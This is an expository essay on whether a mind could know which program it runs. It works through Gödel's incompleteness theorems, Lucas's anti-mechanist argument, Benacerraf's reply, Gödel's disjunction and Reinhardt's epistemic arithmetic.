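# Whether a mind could know which program it is running

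## Programs, formal systems and Gödel's theorems

Mechanism here is the thesis that some computer program prints exactly the mathematical statements a mind can prove. Suppose someone hands you a printout of a program and tells you that it is the one your mind runs when you do mathematics. Could you ever know that this is true? You might run the program for a while and find theorems you have proved in its output, but that wouldn't prove that its output always matches what you can prove. Two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 seem to rule out such a proof, at least on some assumptions about what you know of yourself. Philosophers and logicians have argued since the 1960s over what those assumptions are and whether they hold for anyone.

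In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) leaves aside creativity, moral judgment and falling in love, and asks only about the mathematical statements that an idealized mind could produce in principle. The problem is usually posed this narrowly so that it is definite enough for a theorem to apply to it.

### Programs and what they print

The exact notion of a program goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which described a class of imaginary devices now called Turing machines. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol or a blank. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of finitely many states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine which symbol the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape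 and which state it enters next. The program is the finite list of instructions that specifies these steps for each combination of state and symbol.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example of a machine with a four-line program. In state 1, on scanning a 0, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, on scanning a 0, it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. The other two lines cover scanning a 1, which never happens if the tape starts full of zeros. The machine writes 010101 and so on for ever.

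The definition of a Turing machine deliberately sets no limit on time or tape, so some Turing machines could finish their work only with more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything that can be computed by following a definite procedure. A proof that no Turing machine can do some task therefore applies to every ordinary computer too.

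Since a program is a finite text, a single number can represent it. If each character is given a three-digit code and the codes are written in a row after a 1, the result is one long number, e, called the program's index. Removing the 1 and splitting the remaining digits into groups of three recovers the program. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf relied on a numbering of this kind in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), which brought the notation W_e into the debate. W_e is the set of sentences that program e eventually prints. Anyone patient enough will see any given sentence in W_e appear, but waiting never shows that a sentence is not in W_e, because the program might still print it later. For some programs, no mechanical test can determine in advance, for every sentence, whether it will appear.

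Gödel wrote about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether any given sequence of formulas is a proof. One can therefore write a program that runs through all finite sequences of formulas, checks each one and prints the last line of every proof. Its output is exactly the system's theorems. Conversely, suppose a program prints theorems, including whatever follows logically from those it has already printed. The record of its run up to any printed sentence can serve as a proof of that sentence, because the record can be checked mechanically against the program. Koellner describes this correspondence between formal systems and programs as a basic theorem of the theory of computation. Gödel's results therefore carry over to programs without loss, and what follows states them in that form.

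The four-line machine also shows why the phrase "your program" is ambiguous. If you change what the machine does on scanning a 1, you get a different program with a different index but the same output. You can also add any number of lines for states the machine never enters without changing the output. Unused lines can be added to any program, so if one program prints a set, infinitely many do. Mechanism as defined above concerns only outputs. The person with the printout therefore need not have found the instructions actually at work in your head, only some e for which W_e contains exactly what you can prove.

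Even so, knowing that a given e fits means knowing specifically that W_e is what you can prove. This goes beyond knowing that you can prove certain theorems, which you learn by proving them. It also goes beyond knowing that some program prints everything you can prove, including the theorems you have not reached yet. That is a general claim about what sort of thing your mind is, and you could know it without having a particular program in mind.

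You can know that some program prints a set without knowing which program does. Suppose someone tosses a coin and nobody looks. Let S be the set whose only member is the word "heads" if the coin fell heads, and the word "tails" if it fell tails. You can write two one-line programs, one for each word, and be certain that one of them prints S, but not know which. You can also know which program prints a set without knowing what the set contains. If S instead contains only the digit in the 10^100th decimal place of π, you can write a program that computes this digit and prove that the program is correct.

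No mechanical method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they print the same set. So even if you had one program that you knew matched your own output, you might be unable to tell whether a different program in the printout matched it too.

### Consistency, soundness and factivity

A program is consistent if it never prints both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if it prints only true sentences. Every sound program is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent program may print false sentences as long as it never prints their negations. By the ordinary rules of logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a theorem-printing program that contradicts itself once will eventually print every sentence in its language.

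Knowledge has a property that resembles soundness. A person can believe that 7 is even, and feel sure of it, but cannot know it, because it is false. Write K for "it is known that" or, as most of this debate has it, "the mind in question can prove that". The principle that whatever is known is true then reads

Kφ → φ

for every sentence φ, and its name is factivity. If what a mind can prove is exactly W_e, then the mind satisfies factivity just in case program e is sound.

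A mind can satisfy this principle without knowing that the principle holds. Everything the mind proves may be true although it has no proof of this, just as every entry in an almanac can be correct without any entry saying that they all are. Koellner assumes that the idealized mind both satisfies the principle and knows it, to give opponents of mechanism as much as they could ask for.

### The incompleteness theorems

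Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, is that if program e is consistent and prints a modest amount of arithmetic, then there is a sentence of arithmetic such that e prints neither the sentence nor its negation. Seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough arithmetic for the theorem to hold. It also applies to far stronger programs, such as one that prints the theorems of standard set theory.

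Gödel's proof constructs a sentence of this kind from e. It first numbers the formulas of arithmetic, much as one numbers programs, so that claims about what e prints can be restated as claims about numbers. "Program e prints sentence number n" becomes "there is a number that codes a run of program e ending with sentence number n", and we can check by calculation whether a given number codes such a run. So whenever e prints a sentence, e also prints the arithmetical statement that e prints that sentence, since a single calculation establishes it.

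The clever step concerns substitution. Take a formula with a gap for a number, such as "x is prime". Putting a particular number into the gap is a purely mechanical operation, and so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, is the matching operation on code numbers. Arithmetic can therefore describe it. Now consider the formula

B(x): program e does not print the sentence that results from putting x into the gap of formula number x.

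B has a gap too, and it has a number of its own; call it b. Put b into the gap. The result is B(b), and this is Gödel's sentence G. To find out which sentence G is about, follow the description: it is the one that results from putting b into the gap of formula number b, and that is G. So arithmetic proves

G ↔ "program e does not print G".

People often gloss G as a sentence that says of itself that e does not print it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, this gloss helps the intuition but suggests too much, since the proof shows only that G and the statement that e does not print G have the same truth value, not the same meaning.

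Suppose e prints G. Then e also prints the statement that it prints G, and by the equivalence, this implies the negation of G. So e is inconsistent. If e is consistent, therefore, it does not print G, and G is true because it is true exactly when e does not print it.

Suppose instead that e prints the negation of G. If e is sound, the negation is true, which means that e also prints G and has contradicted itself again. This half of the argument assumes more than consistency. Gödel assumed a property stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness, and Rosser removed the need for it by constructing a different sentence. For G itself, the extra assumption is needed. If the negation of G is added as an axiom to a consistent e, the new program is still consistent, because e could not prove G, but it now prints a falsehood.

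A different program can prove G, for example by having it as an axiom, but that program then has a Gödel sentence of its own. In general, the recipe for G is mechanical and starts from e, so anyone who knows the recipe and has the program's code can write down its Gödel sentence. Someone who has only a sealed box that emits theorems can't do this, because they have no code to apply the recipe to.

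The second theorem concerns consistency itself. Let Con(e) be the arithmetical statement that program e does not print "0 = 1". For a program that prints every consequence of what it prints, this amounts to saying that e is consistent. The first half of the argument about G showed that if e is consistent, then e does not print G, and given slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, e can carry out that half itself. So e prints

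Con(e) → G.

If e also printed Con(e), it would print G, but we have seen that a consistent e never prints G. So no consistent program of this kind prints the statement of its own consistency.

Whether e can prove its own consistency depends on how one words the statement. Rosser used an artificial definition of "e prints" that picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one whenever e is consistent, and e can prove the statement when it uses this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how one describes the program and not just on which sentences it prints. The second theorem also doesn't rule out proving consistency by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, using a principle of induction that goes beyond those axioms.

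Martin Hugo Löb generalized the result in 1955. Löb's theorem holds for every sentence A:

if e prints "if e prints A, then A", then e prints A.

A program can prove that it is right about a sentence only if it also proves the sentence. The second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is "0 = 1". The conditional "if e prints A, then A" has the same form as factivity, with "e prints" in place of K. If e is sound, every conditional of this form is true, but e prints only those whose A it also prints.

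### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas uses these results to argue against mechanism. He asks the mechanist to propose a specific machine as a model of the mind. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot produce as true. A human being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so the machine is not an adequate model. Since the same reply works for any other machine, Lucas concludes that minds are not machines. The argument requires the mind to be consistent and to know that it is. Benacerraf replied that it shows at most that if I am a machine, I may be unable to find out which one.

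## Gödel and Benacerraf: a machine that cannot identify itself

Gödel had reached much the same conclusion sixteen years before Benacerraf. He presented it in his American Mathematical Society Gibbs lecture, *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, at Brown University on 26 December 1951. The lecture did not appear in print until 1995, and Benacerraf's paper does not mention it.

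### The Gibbs lecture

Gödel distinguishes objective mathematics, the set of all true mathematical statements, from subjective mathematics, the set of all statements that the human mind can prove. The incompleteness theorems show that no sound program prints all of objective mathematics, because such a program never prints the true statement of its own consistency. Whether some program prints all of subjective mathematics is a separate question.

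The standard axioms of arithmetic do not prove their own consistency, but a stronger system with axioms about sets of numbers does. That system cannot prove its own consistency either, but a system with axioms about sets of sets of numbers can, and the series continues up into set theory. A mathematician who accepts every system in the series can therefore prove more than any one of them. But as Koellner points out in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, this shows only that the mathematician can prove more than each system in this series. Some other program might print everything the mathematician can prove.

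Gödel accordingly drew a conditional conclusion. Suppose someone writes down some axioms and rules, sees with mathematical certainty that they are correct, and adds that they contain all the mathematics he can prove. He contradicts himself. If he sees that the axioms and rules are correct, he sees just as clearly that they are consistent, and their consistency does not follow from them. In the vocabulary of programs:

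if you can prove that program e is sound, then W_e is not everything you can prove.

This leaves room for a program that prints everything you can prove but that you can't prove to be sound. Gödel says that a finite rule might produce all the axioms we find evident, but that we could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. A finite rule here amounts to a program. Sieg's *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020) reports that Gödel told his audience the most satisfactory way to define a finite procedure was Turing's, in terms of a machine with a finite number of parts.

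Such a mind would be a machine that could not completely understand its own functioning. Gödel adds that it would mistake this inability for a sign that its powers were inexhaustible. If he is right, our sense that we could go beyond any program we were shown is poor evidence against mechanism, because such a machine could have the same sense.

Gödel put the point slightly differently in conversation with the logician Hao Wang, whose record of it Koellner quotes. He grants that a theorem-proving computer might be equivalent to mathematical intuition, though he thinks this highly unlikely for other reasons. If there is such a computer, then either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. You might have the full code and be unable to prove that it is sound. Or you might be sure that the program is sound because you have described it as "whatever program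 prints the things I can prove", and you are sure that you prove only truths. But that description doesn't give you any of the code.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel also drew a conclusion that does not depend on what the mind knows about itself. Suppose program e prints exactly what the mind can prove, including basic arithmetic.

1. The mind proves only truths, so e is sound and therefore consistent.
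2. So Con(e), the arithmetical statement that e is consistent, is true, and by the second incompleteness theorem e does not print it.
3. The negation of Con(e) is false, so e does not print that either.
4. The mind can prove only what e prints, so it can prove neither Con(e) nor its negation.

So either no program prints exactly what the mind can prove, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems, meaning mathematical questions that the mind could never settle by proof. Gödel stated the second possibility in terms of Diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, and he called the disjunction a mathematically established fact. Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, uses Solomon Feferman's name for it, "Gödel's dichotomy". The name is a little misleading, because Gödel allowed that both possibilities might be true.

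Gödel himself believed that no program matches the mind and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but did not think he could prove either claim. According to Sieg, he said as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. He also thought that materialists would be unhappy with either outcome. If no program matches the mind, he argued, then the mind's workings do not reduce to those of the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, then we did not make up mathematics, since a creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creation. That last step looks weak, because people made up the rules of chess without knowing whether White can always force a win.

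The derivation also applies to the person with the printout. If e is your program, then whether e ever prints "0 = 1" is one of your absolutely unsolvable problems. You could read every line of the code without settling it, even if you were certain that you would never prove that 0 = 1.

Even with a program's full text in view, it can be very hard to tell whether the program is consistent. Koellner gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, gives a short proof that no mechanical procedure can sort the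 consistent programs from the inconsistent ones.

### What Lucas has to mean by "prove"

Benacerraf came to the subject through Lucas, and he starts by cautioning that no argument of this type can draw a philosophical conclusion from the incompleteness theorems without philosophical premises. The theorems usually refute a combination of views. Suppose someone believes that, for every sentence in the language of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's formal system, exactly one of the sentence and its negation is true, and also that a sentence in that language is true exactly when it is a theorem of the system. Rosser's version of the first theorem shows that at least one of these beliefs is false, but a person can keep either one by giving up the other. Benacerraf calls this a Duhemian point, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis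 alone. Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, accepts the point as entirely valid.

Benacerraf next questions what Lucas means by "prove". Lucas says that he can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true and that the machine cannot produce it. Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud and asks what exactly Lucas can do that Maud can't. Maud can prove that its Gödel sentence follows from its consistency, and Gödel's theorem gives Lucas only the same conditional. If Lucas means only that he can derive the sentence in some consistent system, Maud can match that as well. Adding the sentence to Maud's axioms gives such a system, and Maud can prove that the sentence is derivable in it.

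Lucas needs a sense of "prove" that is not tied to any one formal system and in which nobody can prove a falsehood. He never makes clear whether such a sense exists. Benacerraf grants that it does for the sake of argument, although an appendix to his paper derives a paradox from principles very similar to those he grants.

### The argument step by step

Let S be the set of all sentences you can prove in this sense. Everything in S is true. Let S* be the set of all sentences that follow from S by ordinary logic. Benacerraf distinguishes the two sets because some deductions are too long or complicated for a person to follow, so S probably lacks some of its consequences.

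Whatever follows logically from truths is true, so everything in S* is true, and S* is consistent. You have just followed a proof of this, so the statement that S* is consistent belongs to S, and therefore to S*. The second incompleteness theorem prevents consistent programs from proving their own consistency, but it doesn't apply here because we have not assumed that any program prints S*. You can prove in the same way that any program that prints only members of S* is consistent.

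The derivation in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* has twenty numbered steps, and step 9 consists of three assumptions about a single program e:

- **9a.** You can prove that W_e contains basic arithmetic.
- **9b.** You can prove that W_e is part of S*.
- **9c.** S* is part of W_e.

In 9a and 9b, "you can prove" means that the statement belongs to S*. In 9c, the mechanist assumes that program e prints everything that follows from what you can prove. This assumption has to be true, but you need not be able to prove it. The contradiction arises as follows.

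1. By 9b, you can prove that e prints only members of S*. You can also prove that any program that prints only members of S* is consistent. So you can prove that e is consistent.
2. What you have proved is a statement about a set of sentences, and Gödel's theorem concerns the arithmetical statement Con(e). But you have the code of e, and by 9a you can prove that e contains basic arithmetic. This allows you to write out Con(e) and prove that it is true exactly when e is consistent. So Con(e) belongs to S*.
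3. By 9c, e prints everything in S*. So e prints Con(e).
4. Whatever you can prove is true, so by 9a, e really does contain basic arithmetic. A consistent program that contains arithmetic does not print its own consistency statement. So e is inconsistent.
5. By 9b, again because whatever you can prove is true, everything e prints belongs to S*. So S* is inconsistent. But S* is consistent.

The second theorem applies only to programs that print every consequence of what they print. Program e does, because 9b and 9c together make W_e the same set as S*. Benacerraf takes "basic arithmetic" to mean the seven axioms that suffice for the first theorem, but the usual proof of the second requires slightly more. Nothing else changes if 9a covers the stronger axioms too.

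Benacerraf uses 9a and 9b twice each. In steps 4 and 5 they only have to be true, but in steps 1 and 2 you have to be able to prove them. He thinks Lucas overlooked this difference. Lucas assumes that there is a formal system for arithmetic all of whose theorems he can prove, but he needs to be able to prove that he can prove them all. Someone might prove each sentence a program prints, for as long as it runs, and still have no proof that this would always continue.

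### What the contradiction rules out

Lucas would say that 9c is the assumption to give up, since no program prints everything he can prove. Benacerraf replies that the contradiction only shows that 9a, 9b and 9c are not all true of the same program. Mechanism survives if 9a or 9b fails. What follows is this:

for any program e that prints all of S*, either you cannot prove that e contains basic arithmetic, or you cannot prove that you can prove everything e prints.

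Of these two failures, that of 9b matters more for self-knowledge. Suppose you could prove that W_e and S* are the same set. Presumably you can also prove that the axioms of arithmetic are among the things you can prove, so you could prove that W_e contains them, and 9a would hold. All three assumptions would then be true. So if you are a machine, you cannot prove of any program, given by its code, that its output is S*. This applies to all of the infinitely many programs that print S*.

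Strictly speaking, 9c does not say that you are a machine. You can actually prove only S, which may be smaller than S*. Benacerraf points out that S might be so irregular a selection from the output of a sound program that no program prints exactly S. You would then not be a machine, but you would prove less than one, whereas Lucas wanted to show that a mind can prove more. A mechanist still cannot use the gap between S and S* to escape the argument, because if some program prints exactly S, adding instructions to draw all the logical consequences gives a program that prints exactly S*.

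Benacerraf states his conclusion cautiously, and with good reason. He writes that it seems consistent with his argument that he is a Turing machine with a program so complex that he can't discover what it is, and that if he is a Turing machine, then "perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

Benacerraf found that one attempt to derive a contradiction from mechanism fails, but another might succeed, so he did not prove that a machine could be in this position. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson later proved that no contradiction follows for formal versions of the claim.

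He might also be an inconsistent machine. An inconsistent program that prints all the consequences of what it prints will print every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so the argument puts no limit on what it prints about itself. Lucas holds that we know we are consistent, apart from our mistakes, and that we must assume so to be able to think at all. Benacerraf does not find this very convincing. Needing an assumption does not prove it, and a person who contradicts himself on one subject can usually still think well enough about others.

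"Ascertain" could also mean several things, and the argument rules out only ascertaining by mathematical proof. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Shapiro (2006) restates the conclusion in this narrow form: if a suitably idealized version of me is Turing machine e, then I cannot prove that I am e. He adds that I might have very good inductive evidence that I am. A person could therefore hold the right printout and believe, on excellent grounds, that it was the right one.

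At the end of his paper, Benacerraf makes the bolder claim that if he is a Turing machine, his nature prevents him from obeying Socrates' injunction to know himself. He makes this claim only after setting aside the possibility that 9a is false. The claim also depends on reading "know" as "be able to prove". His earlier, more cautious wording is closer to what he has shown.

His remark about complexity also applies to a contest that Lucas proposes. The mechanist submits a definite program as a model of the mind, and Lucas tries to find something that the mind can prove and the program can't. If the mechanist is bound to lose every round, Lucas says, mechanism is false. Benacerraf is willing to suppose that Lucas would win every round. But the mechanist can submit only programs he can devise, and if human beings are machines, those programs may all be much simpler than the one he runs. A machine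 more complex than the programs he submits might also win every round against him.

### Transparent names and the black box

Step 2 of the argument works only if you have the code of program e, because Con(e) is built from that code. Benacerraf calls a name for a machine transparent if a mechanical procedure can recover the program from the name. The index e is transparent because anyone can decode it, but "the machine in the next room" is not, since none of the program's instructions can be worked out from those words.

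Suppose you have a black box that prints theorems. Benacerraf asks what reason there is to think that he or Lucas could determine its program by watching its output. However long you watch, you will have seen only finitely many sentences, and infinitely many programs print those sentences first and then continue differently. You may know that the box is a consistent machine that contains arithmetic, and so conclude that there are sentences it can neither prove nor refute, but you couldn't write down its Gödel sentence without the code. The general theorem that every such machine has undecidable sentences doesn't set you apart from machines, because a machine can prove it too.

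Lucas's argument has a serious gap. He relies on being able to show, for any formal system with enough arithmetic, that its Gödel sentence is true. At best, he can do this only for systems described to him in a way that shows what their axioms and rules are.

The difficulty is worse when the black box is you. If mechanism is true, the description "the program that prints what I can prove" fits at least one program. To make it fit only one, let m be the smallest index of a program that prints exactly S*. If you know that such a program exists, you can prove that program m is consistent, because it prints exactly S* and S* is consistent. But suppose that m is in fact a particular number with a few million digits. You can't prove the statement Con(m) when m is written out in those digits.

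This is not a contradiction, even though both statements are about the same program. To get from one to the other, you would have to prove that m is the number with those digits, which you cannot do. Similarly, someone holding a sealed envelope with the winning lottery number inside can be certain that the number in the envelope wins without knowing which number wins.

Benacerraf can therefore say that he may go on proving his own consistency, as long as he does not prove it as an arithmetical statement built from his own program. If he were a machine, the second incompleteness theorem would apply to him, but his proof would not conflict with it because he would not be able to connect the proof with his code.

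### An exact copy

Knowing that you are machine e would involve knowing both that you can prove everything e prints and that e prints everything you can prove. But the contradiction arises even if you don't know the second of these, assumption 9c, as long as it is true. The result is therefore stronger than the statement that you cannot identify your own program, as Benacerraf points out.

Suppose a machine in the next room runs the same program as you, and its code is posted on the door. You don't suspect any connection between you and take it for a modest theorem-prover. You try to prove that it has enough arithmetic for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply, and that you can prove everything it can. If you succeed, you can also prove the arithmetical statement of its consistency. But the machine can prove whatever you can, so it proves that statement too. By Gödel's theorem, the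 machine is then inconsistent, and so are you. Therefore, if you are consistent, you cannot prove both claims about the machine. The argument doesn't require you to compare the machine with yourself or suspect that it is your equal.

The limit applies to any machine with the same output as you, whether you built it or found it in a shop, as long as you can decipher its program. So it has little to do with introspection or the difficulty of seeing oneself from outside.

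Benacerraf also remarks that he could simply have assumed that you can prove e consistent, and that he derives this from 9b only to find out why Lucas might believe it. With the simpler assumption, the result extends beyond copies. Suppose that a program prints everything you can prove and much else, together with all the logical consequences, and that you can prove its consistency statement. Then the program prints that statement too, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent. But you have proved that it is consistent, and you prove only truths. So if a program prints everything you can prove, you cannot prove from its code that it is consistent. You may still be able to do this for weaker programs, as when a mathematician uses a theory of sets of numbers to prove that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent.

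One person who heard the result from Benacerraf concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible. The listener reasoned that there can be no such science if people are not machines, and that if they are, there are things they cannot know about themselves or about anyone else with the same output. Benacerraf declined to take sides. If people are machines, the conclusion is hard to accept, because the argument would only prevent a psychologist from proving mathematically that a particular program, given by its code, prints exactly what she and others like her can prove. Psychologists instead propose models of abilities such as memory or reading and test them against what people do, and hardly any of these models cover the set of all theorems that a person could prove.

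## Reinhardt and Carlson: knowing that one is a machine but not which

Benacerraf left open whether there could be a machine that cannot find out which machine it is. In 1985 William Reinhardt stated exact principles about what a mind can prove and showed that they do not contradict mechanism. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved the stronger result that a machine that satisfies these principles could know that it is a machine.

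### Epistemic arithmetic

A consistency proof needs an exact list of assumptions, but nobody has defined what a mind can prove as precisely as Turing defined what a machine can compute. Koellner recommends leaving this notion, written K, undefined and stating the principles that govern it, as logicians do with truth. Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro started this line of work in the 1980s, according to Raatikainen's review of a collection of essays on Gödel's disjunction. Their system, epistemic arithmetic, is ordinary arithmetic with the sign K added. K can go in front of any formula, including one that already contains K, so K(1 + 1 = 2) and KK(1 + 1 = 2) are both formulas.

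The axioms of ordinary arithmetic stay as they were, except that mathematical induction now also covers formulas with K in them. The axioms for K are these:

1. Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of logic.
2. K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
3. Kφ → φ.
4. Kφ → KKφ.
5. Kφ, whenever φ is an axiom of arithmetic or an instance of 1 to 4.

By axiom 1, the mind knows every truth of logic. Most of these have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, so the axioms describe an idealized mathematician. By axiom 2, if the mind knows that φ implies ψ and knows φ, then it knows ψ (closure under modus ponens). By axiom 3, whatever the mind knows is true (factivity), and by axiom 4, it knows that it knows it. By axiom 5, the mind knows all the other axioms.

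It follows that you know everything that can be derived from the axioms. You know the axioms themselves by axiom 5, and by axiom 2 each step of modus ponens leads from things you know to another thing you know. So you may write K in front of the conclusion of any derivation. The same holds for a derivation that uses extra premises, provided that you know those premises, and almost everything below depends on this condition.

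Axiom 5 adds a good deal to axiom 3 in particular, because it yields K(Kφ → φ), so the mind is always right and knows that it is. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives simple examples of machines that are factive, meaning that everything they know is true, but do not know that they are. One machine knows nothing, so it has no false knowledge. Another knows exactly the theorems of ordinary arithmetic, and it does not know that it is factive even though it knows a great deal of mathematics.

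### Three theses

Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism. In the table, "K = W_e" means that the mind can prove exactly the sentences that program e prints.

| Thesis | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = W_e) | Some program prints exactly what the mind can prove. |
| Strong | K ∃e (K = W_e) | The mind knows that some program prints exactly what it can prove. |
| Super-strong | ∃e K (K = W_e) | There is a particular program that the mind knows to print exactly what it can prove. |

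The weak thesis is mechanism itself. The super-strong thesis implies the strong one, which implies the weak one by factivity (what is known is true). The symbolic forms of the strong and super-strong theses differ only in the position of K, which comes before "there is a program e" in the strong thesis and after it in the super-strong one. According to Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2018), Reinhardt first called the strong version the Post–Turing thesis.

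When e stands inside K, as in the super-strong thesis, the mind must know the claim about a specific number, written out in digits. A description such as "the smallest index of a program that prints exactly what the mind can prove" is not enough, because the axioms restrict which descriptions may replace a variable inside K. *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory* (Reinhardt 1985) allows the replacement only if the mind can prove which number the description refers to, and the mind cannot prove this for the smallest index. The restriction serves the same purpose as Benacerraf's requirement that a machine's name be transparent.

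The theses are also difficult to state. K attaches to formulas and not to their code numbers, for reasons to do with paradox, so epistemic arithmetic cannot directly express "for every sentence, the mind can prove it exactly when e prints it". Reinhardt and Carlson therefore state each thesis for one formula at a time. For a formula φ(x) with a gap for a number, the weak thesis is that some program prints exactly those numbers x for which you can prove φ(x). If φ(x) is "Turing machine number x runs for ever", for instance, then some program lists exactly the machines that you can prove to run for ever. If you knew your own program, you could easily write this second program, which would run the first and pick out the sentences of the right form.

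Koellner instead adds a truth predicate, T, to epistemic arithmetic and calls the resulting system EAT. T applies to the code numbers of sentences and obeys the usual rules. For example, the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. T covers only sentences that do not contain T, which avoids the liar paradox. "The mind can prove sentence number n" then becomes "putting K in front of sentence number n gives a true sentence", and since n is a number, one can generalize over it. Mechanism and Gödel's disjunction can therefore each be written as a single sentence. Reinhardt derived the disjunction from the axioms of EAT, so anyone who accepts those axioms must accept it too.

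### Why you cannot know your program

The super-strong thesis contradicts the axioms. Reinhardt was the first to prove this in epistemic arithmetic, and the proof below slightly rearranges a shorter one by Alexander. Suppose there is a program e such that you know that K = W_e. Let G be the Gödel sentence of e, so that arithmetic proves that G is true exactly when e does not print G.

1. You know that G is true exactly when e does not print G, because this is a theorem of arithmetic.
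2. You know that if e prints G, then you can prove G. This is half of what you know in knowing that K = W_e.
3. You know that if you can prove G, then G is true. This is known factivity.
4. From 2 and 3, you know that if e prints G, then G is true.
5. Suppose that G were false. Then by 1, e would print G, and by 4, G would be true. So G is true. You have derived this from premises that you know, so you know G.
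6. Whatever you know, e prints. This is the other half of K = W_e. So e prints G.
7. By 1, G is false. But you know G, so G is true. This is a contradiction.

Alexander observes that the proof uses known factivity only once, in step 3 here. Without that assumption the contradiction disappears, and Alexander has constructed a machine that knows its own program but does not know that it is always right.

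As in Benacerraf's argument, you must be able to prove one half of K = W_e (step 2), while the other half only has to be true (step 6). The new proof is better than his in one respect. Someone could escape his contradiction by denying assumption 9a, that you can prove that e contains basic arithmetic. The seven steps here don't require you to know anything about the arithmetic in e, only to know arithmetic yourself, which the axioms provide. So if e prints everything you can prove, then you cannot prove that you can prove everything e prints.

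The result does not depend on the mind being a machine. Steps 4 and 5 assume only that "e prints" is a condition on sentences that you can write down in the language. Koellner reports that Reinhardt proved the result for any such condition F. If you can prove, for each sentence, that it is true if it satisfies F, then there is a sentence that you can prove and that you can also prove not to satisfy F. The result therefore also covers a mind that is not a machine and whose knowledge matches the output of some device far more powerful than a Turing machine. If the language of arithmetic can describe the device, the mind is no better placed than you are to recognize the description as a description of itself.

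Reinhardt also showed that if you can prove, for each sentence, that it satisfies F whenever you can prove it, then you can prove that you will never prove F consistent. Benacerraf's argument had already established this limit. Reinhardt's theorem adds that you can prove the limit yourself if you know that the program covers everything you can prove.

### Why the proof fails for the strong thesis

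Suppose now that you know only the strong thesis, that K = W_e for some program e. You can still try to follow the seven steps. Let G_e be the Gödel sentence of e, whichever program e is. Since K = W_e, you can prove G_e exactly when e prints it, and e prints it exactly when it is false. You cannot prove anything false, so G_e is true and you cannot prove it.

The reasoning is correct, but it depends on the premise that K = W_e for this e. You do not know this premise for any particular e. You know only that it holds for some e, so you may not write K in front of G_e at the end, as step 5 requires. What you may write is

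K ∃e (G_e ∧ ¬KG_e).

In words, you know that some program has a Gödel sentence that is true and that you can't prove, which is not a contradiction. A proofreader can know that a book contains a misprint she hasn't noticed, but she can't know that the third word on page 90 is such a misprint, because she would then have noticed it. The super-strong thesis is like the second case, because you would know, for a particular program, that its Gödel sentence is true and that you don't know it. This is a contradiction, since if you know that the sentence is true, you do know it.

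So a mind that knows the strong thesis also knows that there are absolutely unsolvable problems. But it can never know of a particular sentence both that the sentence is true and that the mind itself cannot prove it.

Although this argument fails, the strong thesis and the weak thesis might each still contradict the axioms in some less obvious way.

### Reinhardt's proof for the weak thesis

The usual way to show that some assumptions are consistent is to find a reading on which they are all true. Reinhardt used a reading of K that Löb had suggested. Take a fixed formal system that proves only truths. Reinhardt's choice was ordinary arithmetic together with a truth predicate; call it P. Now read Kφ as

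φ is true, and P proves φ.

If φ itself contains K, replace the inner K in the same way first.

Factivity is trivial on this reading, because Kφ means that φ is true and P proves φ. P can prove factivity, since it is a truth of logic, so the mind also knows that its knowledge is factive. Axiom 2 holds because P can apply modus ponens, which preserves truth. For axiom 4, suppose that φ is true and P proves it. P can then also prove that P proves φ, by checking a calculation. So P proves both parts of Kφ, and both are true, which means that KKφ holds.

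The weak thesis also holds. Since P proves only truths, the sentences that are both true and provable in P are the ones provable in P, and a program can print those. The axioms and the weak thesis are therefore all true on this reading, so no contradiction can follow from them. As far as these axioms go, Benacerraf was right that he might be a machine.

This model also shows what the machine doesn't know. Its program is short. It lists the theorems of P and translates them back into sentences about K, and the machine knows enough arithmetic to write the program down and run it. The machine knows that it can prove the sentences that are true and provable in P. We can see that the words "true and" make no difference, because P is sound. To see this itself, the machine would have to prove that whatever P proves is true. By Löb's theorem, P can prove this only for sentences that it proves anyway.

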